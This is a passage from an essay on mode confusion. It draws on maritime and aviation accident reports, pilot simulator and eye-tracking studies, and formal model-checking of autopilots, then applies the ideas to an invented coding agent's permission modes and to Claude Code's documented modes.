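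This is a wrong-mode case. The unresponsive wheel correctly indicated that the helmsman's station did not control the rudder, but the crew took it to mean that no station did. The throttle error is closer to a wrong-scope case, if the sailor thought that slowing one shaft had slowed both. Neither the Navy's narrative nor the Singaporean timeline describes what the consoles displayed, so we can't tell whether the crew overlooked or misread a clear display of which station was steering, or lacked that information.

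Checking the lee helm would have been enough to correct the mistake, but the crew was poorly prepared to think of it. The US Navy later said that nobody on the bridge watch, including the captain, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure.

The sequence of events is well established, and the NTSB agreed that steering was available throughout. The evidence for what the crew believed is also better than in the other cases, because the helmsman reported it aloud at the time.

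### The GitLab outage

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. In 2017 its primary database server was db1.cluster.gitlab.com, and a secondary server, db2.cluster.gitlab.com, kept a copy of the data. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the secondary fell so far behind that engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything from the primary again.

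The copying tool started but produced no useful output. One engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to wipe the secondary's directory again, but ran the deletion on the primary. When the engineer stopped it, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained, according to GitLab's first account. The site was down for about 18 hours. The company permanently lost roughly six hours of changes, affecting at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and some 700 new accounts.

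The engineer mistook one server for another, so the case belongs under wrong object. If the command prompt, the text at the start of each line, showed db1, the engineer misread or ignored a correct display. Without a server name there, the engineer had only memory to go on. The postmortem doesn't specify what the prompt showed, but it lists a plan to change the prompts "to more clearly differentiate between hosts and environments", which suggests that they already gave some indication.

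The engineers also mistook the tool's silence for a sign of trouble, and that led to the second deletion. A colleague who was away that evening later explained that the tool normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data. GitLab's own instructions did not mention this behaviour.

GitLab's two accounts differ slightly on the timing. In the first, the engineer noticed the mistake after a second or two. In the postmortem, the engineer stopped the deletion a second or two after noticing. Both figures describe the deletion, and the engineer may have had the wrong server in mind for much longer. The postmortem doesn't explain how the engineer noticed the mistake.

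It is clear what the engineer did, but GitLab's analysis doesn't address why the engineer mistook the primary server for the secondary. The company used "the 5 Whys", a method in which investigators keep asking why each event happened. They first answered that someone had accidentally removed the primary's data instead of the secondary's. They then asked why anyone was removing data at all, and answered that the secondary needed rebuilding. Their remaining answers traced that need to spam and a mistaken abuse report.

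### What accident reports can establish

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that something can happen. The Royal Majesty grounding shows that experienced officers can read numbers from a screen every hour for more than a day without taking in a label on the same screen. Few laboratories could run an experiment that long, or with real consequences. Recorded data can also establish the order of events. On the McCain, for example, it showed that control of the steering had moved to another station before the helmsman reported losing it.

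Beliefs are harder to recover because no instrument records them. The helmsman made his report while he was confused. The Royal Majesty's officers testified afterwards, when their careers were at stake, and one of them had already misled his captain about a buoy. For Flight 148, investigators had to infer what the crew believed from the aircraft's path.

Investigators also know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. This bias makes the clues that mattered stand out from everything else people saw and heard at the time. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) acknowledges in an opening notice that the commission's understanding of events may differ substantially from the understanding people had then.

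The NTSB's treatment of the Royal Majesty shows how hard it is to allow for this. Before the grounding, fishermen radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought his ship was. The NTSB found it reasonable that he did not respond, since the call was not urgent and was mixed with conversation in Portuguese. But it held that he should have checked his position promptly when lookouts reported the red lights. That may be right, since the reports came from his own crew. But to judge it fairly, we would need to know how often lookouts report unexplained lights on voyages that end safely.

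One partial remedy for hindsight is to put someone else in the same situation. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau ran a "substitution test" in a ship simulator to assess whether another person would have responded differently to the events before the McCain collision. Such a test removes hindsight only if the participants do not know what is coming, which is difficult to arrange after a famous accident.

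A separate problem is selection by outcome: investigators study the occasions that ended badly. Suppose that people read a certain display correctly or incorrectly on *N* occasions, that they misread it with probability *m*, and that a misreading leads to an accident with probability *h*. The expected number of accidents is

*N* × *m* × *h*.

Two displays can lead to the same number of accidents even if people misread one a hundred times as often as the other. Suppose each display is used a million times. If people misread the first once in 10,000 uses, and one misreading in 100 ends in an accident, we expect one accident. If they misread the second once in 100 uses, but only one misreading in 10,000 ends in an accident, we also expect one.

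We lack information about uneventful days. The Royal Majesty's officers had seen SOL and DR during earlier dropouts and had switched the autopilot to another setting until the signal returned. They seem to have read the display correctly, although the alarm may have prompted them more than the letters did. We know this only because the ship later ran aground. Similarly, after the Strasbourg crash, people reported a number of other incidents, which the French commission then had to investigate.

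Even a count across many accidents doesn't show how often crews using badly designed equipment make mistakes. The NTSB quotes Rothblum and colleagues (1995) on a study of 100 accidents at sea, in which poor equipment design was a partial cause of one third. Because the study covered only accidents, it leaves out the times when crews used such equipment without one. To measure how often people miss a change of mode, researchers need a setting such as a simulator, where they can count every change, including the ones people notice.

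### Misreading and design faults

"The operator misread the display" can sound like a complete explanation, and it points towards retraining or punishing the operator. Critics reply that an accurate display can still be badly designed, and that blaming the operator leaves the design fault in place for the next person.

The Royal Majesty case strongly supports this reply. The warning letters were much smaller than the ordinary text on the screen, and the dead-reckoned coordinates looked exactly like satellite ones. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The NTSB concluded that a louder or longer alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The French commission similarly thought that the design of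 the Airbus's vertical controls made certain errors more likely when the workload rose suddenly.

The inquiries into the McCain show how much wording matters. The US Navy attributed the accident to the crew's mistakes in operating the controls, poor knowledge of the system and failure to follow the rules of navigation. The NTSB agreed about the events but said the probable cause was the Navy's lack of oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the crew's loss of situation awareness and the use of the backup steering mode as contributing factors.

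People can also blame design too much. Riviera, a trade publication, covered the NTSB's report under the headline *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* and reported that the Navy would replace touchscreen throttles with mechanical controls. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention touchscreens. Better alarms would probably have kept the Royal Majesty off the shoal, but the second officer also chose to report a buoy he had not seen, which deprived the captain of a reason to check the ship's position while there was still time.

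## Simulator studies of pilots' mode awareness

In a simulator, researchers can put an autopilot into the wrong mode at a chosen moment and count how many pilots notice. They can also record where the pilots look and ask them what they believed. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used such studies to measure mode awareness, which is how well pilots can follow what the automation is doing and predict what it will do next.

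### How an airliner announces its modes

Pilots have two ways of instructing the autoflight system, which steers the aircraft and controls its engines. They can dial a single altitude, speed, heading or rate of climb into a control panel and press the button for the matching mode. Or they can type a route, including altitudes and speeds, into the flight management computer and select a mode that follows it. The mode that follows the vertical part of the route is called VNAV (vertical navigation).

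The system shows its active modes as abbreviations, such as VNAV PTH, on the same display as the artificial horizon. Pilots call these abbreviations flight mode annunciations. Pitch, roll and engine thrust each have their own, so a pilot has to combine several to work out what the aircraft will do. The target altitude or speed may appear elsewhere, on the control panel or on one of the computer's many pages.

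*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes ways the system can also change modes by itself. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding that altitude. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 requests a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its safe range, the system abandons the requested rate and enters a mode called level change, which keeps the speed safe. The rate of climb can then change sharply.

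A pilot's input can also change the mode indirectly. On the Airbus A320, choosing a lower altitude normally only sets a new target. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its old target and about to level off, the same action starts a descent with the engines idling. Sarter and Woods thought a pilot had unknowingly triggered this change before an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore.

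### What pilots of the 737 knew

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Their examples included 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes and 38 of trouble with how VNAV calculates its path. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so these results may not represent the whole group.

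The researchers then designed a one-hour flight around the problems the pilots had described. Twenty pilots flew it in a training simulator, each with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. During the flight, the researchers introduced faults and asked the pilots what the system would do in various situations.

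Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about how the modes worked.

| Question | Correct answers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | 4 |
| Which two main annunciations will appear during take-off? | 5 |
| When does the go-around mode, for breaking off a landing, become available? | 5 |
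| What are the three ways to leave the automatic approach mode? | 3 |
| What happens if you ask for too steep a climb? | 9 |
| Where does a descent in VNAV's path mode end? | 12 |
| Where does a descent in VNAV's speed mode end? | 9 |

A correct answer to the take-off question includes disconnecting the autothrottle, which moves the throttles automatically. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it first. Sixteen pilots left out this step, although three of them remembered it when the researchers asked about it directly. The question was hypothetical, and some pilots might have done better with their hands on the throttles. Two said they would have held the throttles back by force.

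The researchers also tested whether pilots would notice a real failure in the simulator. During the final descent, they cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at that display. The researchers did not measure the times precisely.

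The same two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation of the A320, one of the most automated airliners of its day. Pilots still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. They also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. The researchers suggested this was because the A320's automation did more on its own. A highly automated aircraft can go wrong while the pilot does nothing, whereas in a simpler system a pilot who has the mode wrong usually has to act before any harm follows.

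### Tracking pilots' eyes

The 737 study showed that pilots lacked knowledge, but not whether they were also failing to look at the annunciations. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk on research at Boeing, Mumaw (2000) described an experiment meant to separate poor scanning of the instruments from poor knowledge of the system. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded their eye movements. An experimenter acted as the second pilot, and the participants took a test of their understanding afterwards. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the results in 2007.

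Mumaw and Billman describe the most informative test in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. While the aircraft was cruising, the researchers put it into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it level past the point where it should start to descend. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the correct mode, VNAV PTH, before that point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation and done nothing, and seven had apparently never looked at it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

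A failure rate of 80% is high, but with only 20 pilots, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The VNAV ALT annunciation in this test was accurate. In other parts of the flight, the researchers changed the annunciations artificially, which presumably made them false, so a pilot who overlooked one had missed an error in the display. In the VNAV ALT test, the seven pilots who never looked at the annunciation kept an old belief, so they did not misread it. The nine who looked may have misread it to mean that the aircraft would descend on schedule, or they may not have registered it.

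### Not looking, not understanding and not foreseeing

A pilot can miss the significance of a mode by not looking at the annunciation, not understanding it, or not foreseeing what will follow, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

Sarter and Woods suggested signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are often busy. *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting*, a study from the Bundeswehr University Munich, uses eye tracking to estimate what a crew is aware of and guides their attention based on that estimate. Such a system might have helped the seven 747 pilots who never looked at VNAV ALT, but if it counted a glance as awareness, it would not have alerted the nine who did look.

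Eye tracking is also an imperfect test of what someone has noticed. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else, or notice a change in peripheral vision. They cite an experiment in which almost half the viewers of a video failed to notice a "gorilla" walking through the scene because they were following another part of the action. The pilots who stared at a display from which the glideslope indicator had vanished may have missed the change in the same way. An explicit warning in place of the missing indicator would probably have helped them more than advice to look at the display more often.

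Drawing more attention to an annunciation doesn't help a pilot who has noticed it but doesn't know what it means. The pilot needs to learn what the mode does, or the display needs to be clearer. For example, "Will not descend" would be harder to misunderstand than "VNAV ALT". Training is the usual solution. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on airline training, recommended that pilots show they can interpret individual annunciations and anticipate what the autoflight modes will do.

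Some pilots know what a mode does but fail to use that knowledge when it matters, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. In the 737 study, three of the 20 pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaved during take-off but did not consider this when they explained how they would stop the aircraft. More facts would not have helped these three. Sarter and Woods recommended practising with the modes in realistic situations, and proposed a display that would show what the automation had done and what it would do next if the modes did not change.

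The published figures from the 747 study do not fully separate these failures. Mumaw and Billman say the nine pilots who looked may not have registered which version of VNAV was active, or may not have known how it behaved. The post-flight test of understanding could help distinguish between these two explanations, but it could not show whether a pilot had thought of the relevant fact when it was needed.

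Progress since then has been slow. Sarter's 2024 review for the FAA, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, found that data on how pilots monitor their displays were still limited, and listed the difference between looking at information and processing it among the research gaps. Newer eye-tracking studies have mostly asked other questions. For example, *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) tested training as a remedy by comparing how pilots monitored the flight path before and after it, but did not try to replicate the VNAV ALT result.

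### Whether missed annunciations matter

Many airlines ask pilots to call out each mode change so that both crew members know about it. In a 2006 study of these call-outs, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews and found that the crews relied little on the displayed mode annunciations and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways. If so, a pilot who never looks at an annunciation may still know what the aircraft is doing.

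Experience on ordinary flights partly supports this view. ACT ARC (2016) reported that crews often missed call-outs or deliberately skipped them when they were busy. Airlines said calling out every change was a burden and could be counterproductive when the change was normal and expected. Research on whether call-outs work was mixed. Airliners evidently fly safely most of the time without crews reading every annunciation.

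Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, agreed that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. But they saw this as the problem, because crews may have little time left to recover once the aircraft does something unexpected. They also acknowledged that most of these misunderstandings in airline service had no significant consequences.

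One of the 737 pilots reported a case in which the crew found the problem late. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they did not update the cruising altitude in the computer, so the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. By the time the pilots worked out why, the aircraft had slowed from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the aircraft dropped at 6,000 feet per minute as the computer steered it back toward the planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

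Much of the disagreement is about how soon a mode change affects the aircraft's behaviour. When the system abandons a climb rate to protect the airspeed, the instruments soon show a different rate of climb, so a pilot who watches them can catch the change without reading the mode annunciation. In level cruise, VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH both keep the aircraft level, so the pilot can't tell from its behaviour which one is active until it reaches the descent point. Björklund and colleagues could therefore be right about most mode changes, even though pilots may still miss the few that have no visible effect until later.

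### From the simulator to ordinary flight

A simulator study can measure how often pilots miss or misread an annunciation, because researchers know how many times the problem occurred and how many pilots caught it. It provides little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary flight or leads to an accident.

The measured rate applies only to the conditions of the study. The researchers chose situations they had reason to think were difficult, and included more of them in an hour than a pilot might meet in months. This could make the pilots look worse than they are. But volunteers who know that researchers are watching may pay closer attention than they would on a routine flight.

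In both the 737 and the 747 studies, an instructor or experimenter also replaced the second pilot. If each member of a real crew had an 80% chance of missing VNAV ALT, independently of the other, both would miss it 64% of the time. The figure would be closer to 80% if they tended to look at the same things and make the same assumptions. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that the two pilots' monitoring can run in parallel, which is a reason to doubt that they are independent. The division of work matters too. According to PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots*, participants who were monitoring switched between tasks more often than those who were flying, though most were cadets using a desktop simulation.

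These studies also don't show how often people would misread an AI agent's trace. Pilots glance at a short abbreviation in a fixed place on the screen, whereas someone supervising an agent reads sentences, which can explain more but take longer to read and scroll out of sight. The percentages therefore can't be applied to text, but the kinds of mode change that confused pilots suggest where people might misread a trace.

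### What the findings predict

**Uncommanded mode changes.** People should be more likely to miss a change that a system makes by itself than one they have just ordered, particularly if its behaviour looks the same for a while afterwards. For example, if an AI agent lost its connection to a live database and switched to a saved copy, its answers would look normal until the copy went out of date. The pilots' 28 reports support the prediction, as does the finding that 11 of 20 pilots could not say what the 737 would do if they asked for too steep a climb. But there are no comparable figures for changes that pilots ordered themselves, so these results do not show how large the difference is.

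When an action has one effect in most situations and a different effect in a few, people should tend to make mistakes in those few, because they have no reason to check the mode after a familiar action. In the 737 study, eight of the 20 pilots switched on the automatic approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude on the control panel. They expected the aircraft to descend and were surprised when it stayed level. Five of the eight were among the experienced pilots, so practice does not seem to remove the problem. An AI agent's "approve" button might cause the same kind of mistake if it normally allows one command but, during a batch job, allows all the remaining commands.

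People should understand rarely used modes less well than common ones, but the evidence for this prediction is weaker than for the other two. Pilots in the survey gave 14 reports of rarely used features that they did not understand and did not consider critical. American pilots seldom used VNAV's speed mode for a descent, yet in the simulator nine of the 20 knew where such a descent would end, compared with 12 for the path mode. Pilots understood both modes poorly, and rarity explains only a small part of that.

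Rarely using part of a system may hide gaps in pilots' knowledge more than it creates them. Pilots can avoid the parts they do not understand, and ordinary flights seldom reveal these gaps. After the simulator session, one pilot told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." If the same is true of people who supervise AI agents, asking them whether they understand a system's modes will miss some gaps that a simulated failure would expose.

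## Predicting mode confusion from a system's design

Simulator studies need a working simulator and trained people to fly it. Designers can find some kinds of mode confusion sooner by comparing a written description of how a system changes mode with a description of how a user thinks it works. They look for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions differ.

### Machines, displays and users' models

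The usual description of a system is a state machine, which lists its possible states and the events that move it from one to another. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, use a vehicle's transmission as an example. It has three states in low gear, two in medium and three in high. The transmission moves between the states within a gear by itself, and the driver changes gear by pushing a lever. Pushing the lever up from the first or second low state selects medium, but pushing it up from the third selects high. A dashboard that shows only "Low", "Medium" or "High" is always accurate, but a driver who sees "Low" cannot tell whether pushing the lever up will select medium or high.

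To state the problem generally, let *d*(*s*) be what the display shows in state *s*, and *n*(*s*, *a*) the state that follows when the user takes action *a*. The user's task requires telling some states apart but not others, so let *c*(*s*) be the group that *s* belongs to. For the driver, the groups are the three gears. Confusion is possible if the machine can reach two states *s* and *t* such that, for some action *a*,

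*d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*) but *c*(*n*(*s*, *a*)) ≠ *c*(*n*(*t*, *a*)).

In other words, two states look alike and the user takes the same action in both, but the action leads to outcomes that the user must tell apart. In the transmission, the second and third low states meet this condition. A dashboard with two versions of "Low", one for each gear that could come next, would remove the ambiguity. It would need four labels, not eight, because the driver doesn't need the other distinctions.

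This condition assumes that users rely only on the current display, but they also remember their own actions and their training. Researchers therefore describe the user's model as a second, simpler state machine, based on the display, the manual and the training. They start the two machines together, apply the same events to both, and examine every pair of states that can result.

Heymann and Degani call a pair an error state if the user's model gives the wrong mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the interface shows but the user's model does not include. For example, a driver whose manual never mentioned the skip from low to high could not make sense of it. Degani and Heymann's 2002 paper on verifying interfaces adds augmenting states, in which the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make. A manual that described a direct shift from high to low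 would create an augmenting state, because this transmission goes through medium.

### The MD-88's lost altitude limit

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and Palmer documented five cases in which the aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analysed one of these cases.

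On this autopilot, the pilot chooses how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. The pilot separately arms a "capture", which ends the climb at a chosen altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a levelling-off mode called ALT CAP and disarms the capture, since ALT CAP now controls the levelling off. But if the pilot then selects another way of climbing, the aircraft leaves ALT CAP with no capture armed and keeps climbing past the chosen altitude.

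The captain in Palmer's case had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and had armed altitude capture. At about 4,000 feet he pushed the airspeed button, and three seconds later the autopilot switched to altitude capture mode (ALT CAP). A tenth of a second later, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

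The mode display was accurate throughout. Its window for armed modes showed ALT and then went blank when the autopilot switched. According to the lecture slide *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot looked at the display before reaching for the wheel, and the autopilot switched while he was reaching. If so, he read the display correctly, but the reading was out of date by the time he acted. At that rate of climb, the window had been blank for roughly 15 seconds when the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. He may also have misread the blank window. It correctly showed that no capture was armed, but his remark suggests he took it to mean that the capture had never armed.

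Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: the pitch mode, which has four possible values, and whether the capture is armed. The pilot's model has one variable, whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. Nearing the altitude doesn't change it, because the pilot thinks of ALT CAP, if at all, as part of how the capture works.

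The two descriptions agree if the pilot expects the aircraft to stop exactly when the capture is armed or the autopilot is in ALT CAP. Rushby used a program called Murφ to try the events in every possible order and look for a disagreement, a technique known as model checking. It took 0.24 seconds to find this one:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects the aircraft to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
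| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by examining a formal specification by hand. They suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found a new disagreement. A pilot who told the autopilot to hold its current altitude partway through the climb would now disarm the capture without expecting to. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, though they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals.

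Rushby changed the design so that holding an altitude only suspended the capture. Murφ then found a third disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during ALT CAP to cancel the capture, the capture would disarm but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button in ALT CAP, and Murφ found no more errors in the seven remaining states.

The last repair is less convincing than the first two, because Rushby changed the pilot's model as well as the autopilot. In the final version, the modelled pilot expects the autopilot to ignore a button press during ALT CAP. But a real pilot might press the button and believe that the capture was off.

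Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation could flip at any moment, and added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the two descriptions always agreed after the action. But the check and the action are a single step in the model, so nothing can change between them. Under that assumption, even the original autopilot would pass the test if it ignored the capture button in ALT CAP. The real aircraft already had an equivalent of the light, in the window that showed ALT, but glancing at it did not help the captain.

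The test with the light also checks for agreement only after the pilot acts. This makes sense for someone predicting what a button will do, but an overseer often needs to know the mode to decide whether to act. A pilot who wrongly remembers arming the capture, and so leaves the controls alone, will fly through the altitude without failing the test.

This analysis illustrates the method more than it proves that the method can predict confusion. Rushby started with a surprise that Palmer had already observed, and did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot. The second and third disagreements were new, but they arose in modified designs that Rushby did not test on pilots.

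### Features that invite confusion

Designers can also look for features that have confused people before. Leveson and colleagues listed six in 1997, based largely on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* (Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues) restates the list. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) explains how to search for most of the features with software.

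| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same input or output means different things in different modes | "33" as an angle or a rate of descent on the Airbus A320 |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations call for different actions | The pilot must respond to "Add drag" but not to "Reduce drag" |
| Indirect mode change | The system changes mode without an instruction from the user | The MD-88's switch to ALT CAP |
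| Lack of feedback | The user cannot see the current mode or a coming change | A descent stops but the mode display stays the same |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The system restricts commands to prevent a dangerous state | A limit blocks a manoeuvre that the pilot needs in an emergency |
| Unintended side effects | An action does something in addition to what the user wanted | Entering a new target also changes the mode |

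The examples of drag messages and the interrupted descent come from Rodriguez and colleagues, who modelled a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11's. They made up many of the details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. In their design, if the aircraft was still too fast 750 feet above the altitude where a speed limit began, the system stopped the descent and levelled off. The pilot saw the message "Speed limit exceed" but no indication that the descent had stopped. The researchers proposed adding "Stop Descent" and "Begin Descent" messages. The system would still change mode by itself, but the pilot would be more likely to know.

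Joshi and colleagues applied automated checks to a representative specification of a flight guidance system, which calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll. They wanted to list every way the system could enter its basic roll mode, a default that pilots never select directly. They started with 19 known ways and tried to prove that there were no others, but the failed attempts revealed two more. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all themselves.

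They also found a hidden mode, a setting that changes how the system responds but does not appear on the user's display. When the pilot pressed a certain switch, a setting visible only on the copilot's screen could determine whether the mode annunciations turned off. The researchers thought this was probably not a significant source of confusion. The main weakness of working from a list is that it turns up many features like this one, which may never cause trouble. Designers also can't simply remove every item on the list, because automation that never changed mode by itself would be much less useful.

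Comparing the machine with a user's model produces a specific sequence of events that ends in a false belief, so the result is easier to judge. Rodriguez and colleagues report that, after the MD-88 analysis, Leveson's group concluded that such a model was necessary because the software specification alone was not enough to identify these errors.

Joshi and colleagues proved that any two different combinations of modes in their system produce different annunciations. This rules out one cause of confusion, but it doesn't mean pilots will notice the difference. The 747's VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH also had different annunciations, and 16 of 20 pilots still failed to correct the mode.

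### An illustration: a coding agent with three modes

The same method works on a small invented example, a coding agent with three modes. In "plan only" mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes. The other two modes are "ask before each change" and "change without asking". The user selects a mode from a menu. When the user approves a plan, the agent returns to the mode it was in before planning.

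This rule gives the machine four states, because the agent has to keep track of where it will return:

| State | Display | Select "plan only" | Select "ask" | Select "without asking" | Approve the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asking | Ask before each change | PA | A | W | Not available |
| W: not asking | Change without asking | PW | A | W | Not available |
| PA: planning, entered from A | Plan only | PA | A | W | A |
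| PW: planning, entered from W | Plan only | PW | A | W | W |

PA and PW have the same display, but approving a plan leads to A from PA and to W from PW. The user needs to tell A and W apart, so the design meets the condition for mode confusion.

Now suppose the user thinks of planning as a cautious mode and assumes that the agent will always ask before each change after a plan is approved. This user's model has only three states, one for each label on the display. If we run it alongside the machine, three actions by the user are enough to produce an error state:

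| Step | Machine | Display | User's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | Ask before each change | Asking |
| User selects "without asking" to rename some files | W | Change without asking | Not asking |
| User selects "plan only" before a risky database change | PW | Plan only | Planning |
| User approves the plan | W | Change without asking | Asking |

The user now expects a prompt before the agent acts on the database, but none comes. Every label was accurate, and the last one shows the correct mode, but the agent may alter the database before the user reads that label.

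A user who remembered the earlier mode and knew the rule would not be surprised, but the rename may have been an hour ago, or a colleague may have chosen the setting. To avoid relying on the user's memory, the designer could change the display in PW to "Plan only. After approval: change without asking", with a matching line in PA. The two states would then look different before the user approves anything. The line would help only if the user read it, but it could not go out of date between the user's glance and click, as the MD-88's display did, because this agent never changes mode by itself.

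Alternatively, the designer could change the transitions so that approving a plan always leads to "ask before each change". PA and PW would then behave identically, and the machine would match the user's three-state model. This repair works even for someone who ignores the display. It would surprise users who expected the agent to go back to working without prompts, but an unexpected prompt usually does less harm than an unexpected change to a database. The designer could also offer two approval buttons, one for each mode, so that the result depends on the button and not on the agent's history.

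### The modes of a real coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has similar modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a permission mode determines what the agent can do without asking first. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In Plan mode, according to the training course *3.3 Code modes and extras*, the agent explores files and proposes a plan without editing the code.

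Claude Code has several modes in which it can make changes without asking the user. Accept edits mode approves file changes but still prompts the user before running other commands. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The bypassPermissions mode approves nearly everything. A user could therefore know that prompts are off without knowing which actions no longer trigger them.

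In a terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to move from Manual to Accept edits to Plan, and a status bar shows the active mode. Anthropic says that optional modes come after Plan, so one more press should return the user to Manual if there are none, but turn on auto mode if that is the next one available. If the screen looks the same in both cases before that press, the design meets the condition for confusion. Someone who had learned on one computer that a single press from Plan restored the prompts could turn on auto mode by doing the same on another.

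The risk may be small, because the status bar shows the new mode immediately and some terminal sessions display a notice about switching to auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, at launch, developers also had to enable auto mode before it appeared in the cycle, so they would have had reason to expect it.

A clearer example of a missing prompt involves tools that developers build for the agent. A developer can set a tool to "always_ask" and write a callback, a function that decides whether to allow each use. But Anthropic says that in auto, plan or bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code can approve the tool's use before the callback runs. A developer who took the setting's name literally would expect a request every time, but might not get one.

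According to the same documentation, some requests in plan mode go to the classifier when auto mode is available, so one mode's behaviour partly depends on whether another is available. The documented rules could lead to these confusions, but they do not show that Claude Code's users actually make such mistakes.

### How far the predictions go

The results depend on the user's model, which researchers can't observe directly. In the coding example, the original design fails for a user who expects a prompt after every plan but works for one who expects the earlier mode to return. Rushby argues that designers can test a design against plausible expectations, such as those the training materials would create, without knowing what any particular person thinks. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly based their user's model on a pilot's guide, without trying to represent how pilots think.

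This is reasonable for finding design faults, but people forget parts of what they learn. Rushby cites Javaux and Polson, who suggested that people unconsciously simplify their models by dropping parts they rarely use. A designer could therefore remove the rare cases from the manual's description and run the check again. For the coding agent, that might mean removing the rule about returning to the earlier mode.

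Designers and users may also have different models of the same system. Barshi, Degani and colleagues discuss this in connection with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal accidents after crews could not overcome an automated system called MCAS. They argue that formally modelling different perspectives during design can reveal gaps and conflicts between them.

A model checker can show that a confusing path exists, but not how often people will follow it or fail to notice where it leads. In the coding example, approving a plan after working without prompts might happen every day on one team and never on another. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined model checking with simulation to find automation surprises early in design, but measuring how often real users misunderstand a mode still requires observing them.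 Rushby acknowledged that the method does not cover problems caused by heavy demands on an operator's attention or by difficulty recalling the right model.

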